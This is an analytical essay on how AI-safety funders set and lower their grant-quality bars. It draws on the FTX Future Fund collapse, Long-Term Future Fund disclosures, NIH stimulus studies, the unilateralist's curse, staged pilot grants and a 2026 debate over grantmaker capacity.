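Grantees suffer when a funder loses money it has promised, as happened with the FTX Future Fund. The fund was part of Bankman-Fried's foundation, supported AI safety among other causes, and grew quickly in 2022. After FTX collapsed that November, nonprofits that had counted on promised grants didn't receive them, and some that had already been paid faced demands to return the money. Some people who had changed careers because of the new funding had to compete for the funding that remained.

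Kaufman told Transformer that gifts from Anthropic staff shouldn't face such demands, because they come from legitimately earned shares. The shares' legitimate origin protects money that a charity has already received, but not money that a donor has only promised. The estimate of future donations fell by $12 billion in the first three days of trading, only because the share price fell. A funder shouldn't promise a second year of salary based on shares that a donor hasn't yet sold or given away.

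Starting projects on the promise of later funding can put much of their value at risk. In the example, suppose every grant lasts two years and the funder has enough money to pay for 20 in full. Those 20 projects would be worth 30.5 units. The funder could instead start 40 projects and rely on a donor for the second year. If the donor pays, the 40 projects will be worth about 54 units. If not, all 40 will stop halfway, and if half a project is worth a quarter of a complete one, they will be worth only 14 units.

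The cautious funder could still support the next 20 proposals a year later if the donation arrived. Even with a 10 per cent loss from that delay, starting all 40 at once is better only if the donor is at least 88 per cent likely to pay. The funder should also keep the money for grants it has promised in cash or something as safe. Shares might earn more, but they could fall just when donations do, especially if both depend on AI companies.

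The Long-Term Future Fund's income was uncertain in 2023. It had been spending about $1 million a month that spring and had about $993,000 left in early July, roughly one month's grants. Applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90. Open Philanthropy had provided about 45 per cent of the fund's money in 2022, and the fund was trying to depend on it less. At the end of 2022, the fund had raised its bar enough to exclude 28 per cent of the grants it had made earlier that year. It then put on hold roughly the bottom 40 per cent of the grants that cleared the higher bar.

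Raising the cutoff was the right response to having less money, as in the three-round example. Putting proposals on hold instead of rejecting them also let the fund approve them later if donations arrived. But applicants had to wait, and at least one wrote to the fund twice over four months before receiving an explanation. Someone who knows that a decision depends on fundraising can look for other money or take a job, so a funder that puts proposals on hold should tell applicants immediately and give a date after which they can treat silence as a rejection.

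The fund faced the opposite problem in 2026, when its managers decided to step back and close it. They had money left but no later rounds to spend it in. They planned to allocate up to three quarters of the balance themselves, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, because donors had trusted their judgement in particular. The rest would go to the new Transformative AI Fund so it could commit to its first grants before raising money. In knapsack terms, the new fund gave the leftover money a value, so the old managers had no reason to approve weak proposals just to empty the account.

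## Lowering the quality bar

A funder that finds extra money, or brings some forward from next year, can fund proposals it would otherwise reject. In the example round, funding 30 proposals instead of 20 lowers the bar from 1.32 units to 1.20, the estimated value of the 30th-ranked proposal. The ten extra grants are worth about 1.25 units each, compared with 1.52 for the first 20, and raise the total value of the round from 30.5 units to 43.

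Whether this is a good use of the money depends on what else it could do. The calculations below assume that the money would otherwise do 1 unit of good per grant, for example through another fund. The ten extra grants would then produce 12.5 units instead of 10.

### How much worse the next proposals are

Winning and losing proposals differ less in quality than their scores suggest. For each group of proposals in the example, the table compares the value if scores were exact with the value after shrinkage.

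| Place in the ranking | Average worth if scores were exact | Estimated average worth | How many of the ten truly best proposals are here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 2.17 | 1.66 | 5.1 |
| 11–20 | 1.70 | 1.39 | 2.3 |
| 21–30 | 1.45 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| 31–40 | 1.26 | 1.14 | 0.7 |
| 51–60 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| 91–100 | −0.17 | 0.34 | almost none |

The next ten proposals score 0.48 units below the average winner, but the real gap in quality is 0.27. On average, they include one of the ten truly best proposals in the round. The 60 proposals below 40th place include fewer than one in total, so funding far down the list is still a poor bet.

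If scores predicted value as weakly as they predict citations at NIH, the winners would average 1.06 and the next ten 1.03. Lowering the bar would then lose very little value per grant, but none of the grants would be much better than the alternative use of the money.

NIH unintentionally lowered its line in 2009, when the US government gave it $10.4 billion of economic stimulus money to spend within two years. NIH spent about $1.7 billion of this on some 4,500 awards to proposals that reviewers had rated worth funding but that the regular budget could not cover. *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) compared these projects with those that NIH had funded in the usual way. The extra projects had 13.8 per cent less citation impact per dollar, close to the 18 per cent gap in the example. They were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper among the most-cited 5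 per cent, but no more likely to produce nothing at all.

The gap almost disappeared when Park and colleagues adjusted for features such as the team's size and recent grants, so NIH could have predicted much of it from the applications. With other features held equal, the extra money was also more likely than the regular budget to go to investigators who had held NIH grants before. A funder that hopes to bring in new people by lowering the bar should therefore check that the money reaches them.

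A smaller study of the same stimulus money looked at NIH grants to small companies. According to Gowder's summary for the innovation-policy group SSTI, the 479 companies that NIH chose first did about as well as the 19 it added, or only slightly better. With only 19 companies in one group, the study could easily have missed a gap as large as the one Park and colleagues found.

We can also judge grants near the funding line by asking what would have been lost if the line had been higher. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* summarises his 2025 study with Pierre Azoulay, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat. They used review scores to identify the grants from 1980 to 2007 that NIH would not have made with a budget 40 per cent smaller, then looked for links to 557 drugs approved since 2000. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* reports that 51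 per cent of the drugs had a patent citing research from at least one of these lower-ranked grants.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a patent can cite many papers that the drug did not depend on. Only 12 per cent of the drugs had patents in which at least a quarter of the citations were to research from the lower-ranked grants. The 40 drugs with a direct link to an NIH grant are a better test. Fourteen of them (35 per cent) were linked to a lower-ranked grant, which is close to those grants' 40 per cent share of the budget. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the lower-ranked grants were much less productive.

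### What lay near the Long-Term Future Fund's line

Alignment funders rarely describe the proposals they nearly funded. The main exception is the Long-Term Future Fund, which in August 2023 told donors what it would do with different amounts of money over the next six months. Its managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average score passed a threshold. To choose examples for donors, they ranked the previous six months' applications by score, added up the costs from the top, and picked applications at random from each level of spending. They then altered and blended the examples to hide the applicants' identities.

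| Money for six months | Threshold | Examples of what this level would add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | far above 2.9 | A year for a theoretical computer scientist to look for new ways that advanced models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | A year for a machine-learning PhD to develop a new way of interpreting models ($120,000) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
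| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year of theory for a computer scientist whose earlier grant had produced little ($85,000) |
| $10 million | below 2.0 | Conference travel for a student whose paper the managers did not think important ($2,000) |

The threshold at the time was 2.9. A threshold of 2.0 instead of 2.5, a difference of a twentieth of the scale, would have let the fund spend 50% more. Many proposals evidently scored near the threshold, so a small change in it could greatly change how many the fund accepted.

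One fund manager described a typical applicant near the bar as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who showed interest and above-average ability, but whose project did not excite the managers. Sometimes a well-known researcher was keen to mentor the applicant on a project the managers doubted. The median application of this kind would have narrowly failed the threshold the fund used after November 2022 but passed the earlier one, so the fund had been backing people as much as projects.

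The fund said it would normally respond to a windfall by looking for more applications and lowering its bar, rather than saving the money for later years. Its managers thought donors were better placed to decide when to give and could invest idle money better than the fund could. But the managers would not fund a project they expected to do net harm, however much money they had.

In 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more disguised examples of applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected. The smallest was $6,000 for a researcher with a full-time job to spend weekends replacing parts of a neural network with readable programs, and the largest was $175,000 for three years of doctoral work on predicting AI behaviour. Others included $65,000 for a benchmark of goal-directed behaviour in language models and $50,000 for a community of AI safety researchers in Southeast Asia. Several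 of the applicants had published in major venues, so by then a respectable record was not enough to put an applicant clearly above the bar.

A reader complained that the 2024 list did not show which projects had passed, and asked whether some of the others would have passed with a budget 10 to 25 per cent smaller. In the example round, a proposal worth 1.25 units that could do the same work for 10 per cent less would be worth 1.39 per standard grant, enough to clear the original bar of 1.32. Asking applicants near the bar for a cheaper version could therefore let the funder support some of the projects that a lower bar would let in, as long as applicants don't cut the most useful part of the project.

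The nearest counterpart for 2025 is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's account of what its evaluators would have supported with more money. They would mostly have made larger grants to existing organisations. No account this recent covers small grants to individuals. EA Funds, which housed the Long-Term Future Fund and runs its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has promised quarterly reports, the first due before the end of 2026. It plans to explain a selection of its grants. Donors would learn more about its bar if it also described some grants it nearly made.

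### Grants that do harm

A weak alignment grant could do more than waste money, the only harm considered so far. It could also speed up dangerous capabilities or damage the field's standing with governments and other scientists. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026) gave Coefficient Giving's early grant to OpenAI as an example, writing that it "looks fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". Others may judge that grant differently, since nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed without it. But the example shows that harm need not come from proposals with low scores.

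Suppose every proposal in the example has a 5 per cent chance of doing serious harm instead of its usual good. The table shows the expected value of a grant for different sizes of harm. One unit is again the value of an average proposal.

| Loss from one harmful grant | Places 1–10 | Places 11–20 | Places 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 1.58 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 2 units | 1.48 | 1.22 | 1.09 |
| 5 units | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
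| 10 units | 1.08 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 25 units | 0.33 | 0.07 | −0.06 |

If the money would otherwise do 1 unit of good per grant, the next ten proposals are worth funding only if a harmful grant loses less than about 4 units. If it loses 5, the funder should keep the bar where it is. If it loses 10, the funder should raise the bar, because the proposals in places 11 to 20 are no longer worth funding either. With ten extra grants, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one does harm.

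Lowering the bar works better if the funder can tell which proposals are risky. An average risk of 5 per cent could mean that one proposal in five has a 25 per cent chance of doing harm and the rest are safe. If each harmful grant causes a loss of 10 units, funding all of the next ten proposals would yield 6.9 units on average. Funding only the eight safe ones would yield 10 units and leave the money for two grants unspent. A funder could therefore lower its bar for work that can do little harm, such as a course or a replication, and keep it high for public campaigns, work on making models more capable, and anything that would be hard to undo.

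Even a harmless project can create risks for the organisation that pays for it. The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing lead writes in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that some of the grants they were most excited about created legal or reputational risks for the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. These included grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to politics. They took up a disproportionate amount of time, and the lead gradually became less willing to consider them. A bar set in expected value would leave out these risks and the extra time unless the funder added them.

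### When several funders can say yes

A bad proposal can go ahead if just one funder approves it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations in which any one of several well-meaning people can carry out a project alone. Each person makes a noisy estimate of the project's value and acts if the estimate is positive. Whether the project goes ahead then depends on the most optimistic estimate, which, like the top score in a ranking, tends to be too high.

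In their model, errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a project's true value is −1, a single funder would approve it 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one funder approves it is about 50 per cent with four independent funders, and 89 per cent with 13, the number listed at the start. Real funders talk to one another and share some of their errors, so the true figure is probably lower. But the problem gets worse if they all lower their bars together.

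Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person should ask what the project would be worth if everyone else had turned it down. When projects are as likely to be good as bad, and their values vary as much as the errors in estimating them, a lone funder should approve any project with a positive estimate. With two funders, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. The next table applies their model to a harmful project and a good one.

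| | Chance that a project worth −1 gets money | Chance that a project worth +1 gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One funder, bar at 0 | 16 per cent | 84 per cent |
| Four funders, each with a bar at 0 | 50 per cent | over 99 per cent |
| Four funders, each with a bar at 1 | 9 per cent | 94 per cent |

The higher bar prevents most of the harm and loses few good projects, because a good project has four chances to find a supporter. This justifies caution only about projects that might do harm. If the worst outcome is wasted money, having many funders with different tastes is mostly an advantage.

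Funders can also compare notes before deciding. If three have rejected a proposal, the fourth should find out why, since the others may know something about the applicant or the risks. Giving each funder a veto would be a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues show that this reverses the problem, with the most pessimistic person blocking good projects too often.

Critics think the paper makes people too cautious. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Many valuable things began with someone acting against the majority's view. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse affects people who ignore their own fallibility, rather than everyone who acts alone. Both points fit the table, in which funders who allow for their errors still support nearly all the good projects.

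### What happens when money outgrows the field

The ten extra grants may also change what the first 20 achieve. In *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, Lerchenmueller (2018) compared scientists who won their first major NIH grant before NIH's budget doubled with those who won theirs towards the end of the doubling. He matched each with similar scientists who had not yet won one. Relative to their matches, the later winners published 14 per cent fewer papers over five years than the earlier ones, with 16 per cent fewer citations and 9 per cent less novelty. He found no sign that NIH was choosing worse projects. The decline came mainly from the best scientists, who seemed to switch to safer work once an average project was enough to win.

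This is a working paper, and other things may have changed between the two groups of winners. It also does not contradict the stimulus study. In 2009, NIH funded lower-ranked proposals that applicants had already written, so they had no chance to adapt, whereas the budget doubling lasted for years and gave them time to do so. A funder that lowers its bar once, without announcing it, should therefore lose less than one that tells applicants the standard has dropped permanently.

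People are another constraint. A new grantee who leaves a good job at an alignment organisation adds only the difference in value between the new work and the old. Beginners also need mentors, whose number is limited. If 20 grantees share ten mentors and the funder adds ten more grantees, each gets a third less of a mentor's time. Organisations that grow quickly have the same problem with managers.

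The next table shows how each problem on its own would reduce the 12.5 units that the ten extra grants should add. The problem sizes are illustrative, except for the third, which uses the fall in papers that Lerchenmueller reports.

| Problem | What ten extra grants add |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 units |
| Three of the ten new grantees leave work worth 1 unit each | 9.5 units |
| Stretched mentors make all 30 projects 10 per cent less valuable | 8.2 units |
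| Applicants aim lower, making all 30 projects 14 per cent less valuable | 6.5 units |

Any of these problems would bring the value of the extra grants below the 10 units the money could achieve elsewhere. The second and third are especially harmful because they affect the 20 best projects as well as the new ones. But a funder should make the same deductions from the alternative. If the alternative is another alignment fund, that fund will be competing for the same mentors.

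Some grants increase how much further funding the field can use. EA Funds argues that the field is now limited by a shortage of organisations that can hire people and run projects, rather than by a shortage of money or individual researchers. The number of people willing to start an organisation depends partly on how risky it is to try, and a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot goes ahead. If so, lowering the bar for new organisations or for training mentors could make later grants more valuable, whereas lowering it for beginners would use up scarce supervision.

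### Small first grants

EA Funds expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to do enough good to justify the rest. People often take this as a reason to fund more widely, because a failed grant loses only the money spent on it, while rejecting a project that would have succeeded could lose far more value. On the heavy-tailed scale used earlier, the ten truly best proposals in the round are worth an average of 3.9 units each. A funder that could otherwise get 1 unit per grant would break even if only about a quarter of its grants were this good and the rest achieved nothing.

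As noted earlier, however, heavy tails barely change the average value of the next ten proposals. With heavy tails, about 30 per cent of the group's value would come from the one proposal that truly belongs in the top ten, and the funder doesn't know which one that is.

A staged grant, which starts with a pilot like the one described earlier, can help the funder find out. Suppose each of the next ten applicants asks for $100,000, the cost of a standard grant. One is exceptional and would produce 8 units. The other nine would produce 0.5 each, so the average is again 1.25.

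1. The funder gives each applicant $25,000 for a three-month trial, which costs $250,000.
2. It then reviews the results. The review recognises an exceptional applicant 80 per cent of the time and wrongly passes an ordinary one 20 per cent of the time. On average, 2.6 of the ten pass.
3. Each of these receives the other $75,000, which costs $195,000 on average. Trials that stop are assumed to produce nothing.

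The ten applicants then cost $445,000 and produce 7.3 units, or 1.64 per $100,000. Funding them all in full would cost $1 million and produce 12.5 units, or 1.25 per $100,000. The staged grants produce less in total, so they are better only if the funder has a use for the $555,000 it saves. If it spends that money on the proposals ranked 31 to 40, which are worth about 1.14 units each, the whole $1 million produces 13.6 units.

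The result depends on how accurate the review is. If the chance of passing had nothing to do with ability, the funder would get only 0.73 units per $100,000, because it would be paying for trials and then stopping good projects at random. With the same 20 per cent error rate for ordinary applicants, staged funding matches full funding only if at least 55 per cent of exceptional applicants pass the review. Staging also makes little sense when applicants are all about equally good, because there is little difference between them to find.

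Some evidence suggests that small first grants help in other fields. Lerchenmueller cites Sabrina Howell's 2017 study of a US Department of Energy programme, which found that cheap proof-of-concept grants spurred innovation in clean technology and that successful projects attracted private money. In alignment, however, a short trial may put off people who would have to leave a secure job for it. The funder could offer them longer first grants, but it would then pay more for the information it gains from each trial.

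Applicants need to know that money for the second stage exists. In the example, the funder expects to continue 2.6 projects on average, but a reserve for five would be enough about 98 per cent of the time.

### Whether money or judgement is scarcer

In May 2026, grantmakers and their critics argued over why good alignment projects were going without money when funders had so much. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving blamed a shortage of people to assess and create grants, and estimated that a new grantmaker there would direct more than $30 million in the first year, perhaps more than $100 million. Coefficient had closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time designing new organisations and finding founders for them, which takes far more work per dollar than answering applications. 80,000 Hours expects the shortage to delay some of the new money for years.

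The writer Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was not convinced. He named five organisations, including Model Evaluation and Threat Research, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary evaluators direct millions of dollars to groups like these after a month or two of part-time investigation. He argued that either this works and Coefficient could do the same, or it does harm and should stop.

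Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good group might still lack money. Only one is about the quality bar. The group might be able to use more money, but not well enough to clear Coefficient's bar. Another reason is that it might want to depend less on Coefficient. The other two are about staff time. The group might have found new uses for money since its last grant, or be waiting for staff to consider a larger one. A funder could deal with both by deciding faster on groups it already knows.

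Another reader questioned whether there was a shortage. With roughly 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 full-time grantmakers, there would be one grantmaker for every 28 people, or for about every three organisations of average size. A Coefficient employee replied that 1,400 was too low, that the comparison should include people who would join the field if someone funded them, and that grantmakers also help existing grantees to plan, hire and expand. The reply is fair, but counting potential entrants makes the shortage very hard to measure, since almost anyone might join the field.

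The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing lead took a different view from both sides, and thought the main obstacle to spending billions well is the field's ability to notice important ideas that others have overlooked, not how many hours evaluators work. Full-time grantmakers may be badly placed to notice such ideas because they spend little time running organisations or doing research. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) puts more of the blame on donors, arguing that too few are willing to back early, risky projects or put their names to public campaigns.

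One reader asked why Coefficient didn't investigate less thoroughly. Another thought alignment funders were already investigating less than a year earlier, but stressed that this was only an impression. Investigating less leaves a funder knowing less about each grant, which is different from lowering the bar and knowingly accepting weaker grants, although both get money out faster.

A funder with more money than time should compare grants by the value they add per hour of work. Suppose a manager has 100 hours left. Renewing a grant to a familiar group takes five hours and does 1.25 units of good, while developing a new project takes 20 hours and does 1.6. If unspent money would do 1 unit of good per grant, 20 renewals would add 5 units and five new projects would add 3, so the manager should lower the bar and approve the renewals. If unspent money would do 1.2 units per grant, the renewals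 would add 1 unit and the new projects 2.

Alexander's case is therefore strongest if idle money will do little good later. Muehlhauser's is strongest if that money will keep most of its value, or if a new organisation can later use much more than its first grant. Neither offered evidence on how quick and slow decisions turn out. Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund could provide some by having outside experts rate a random sample of each funder's past grants without knowing which funder made them.
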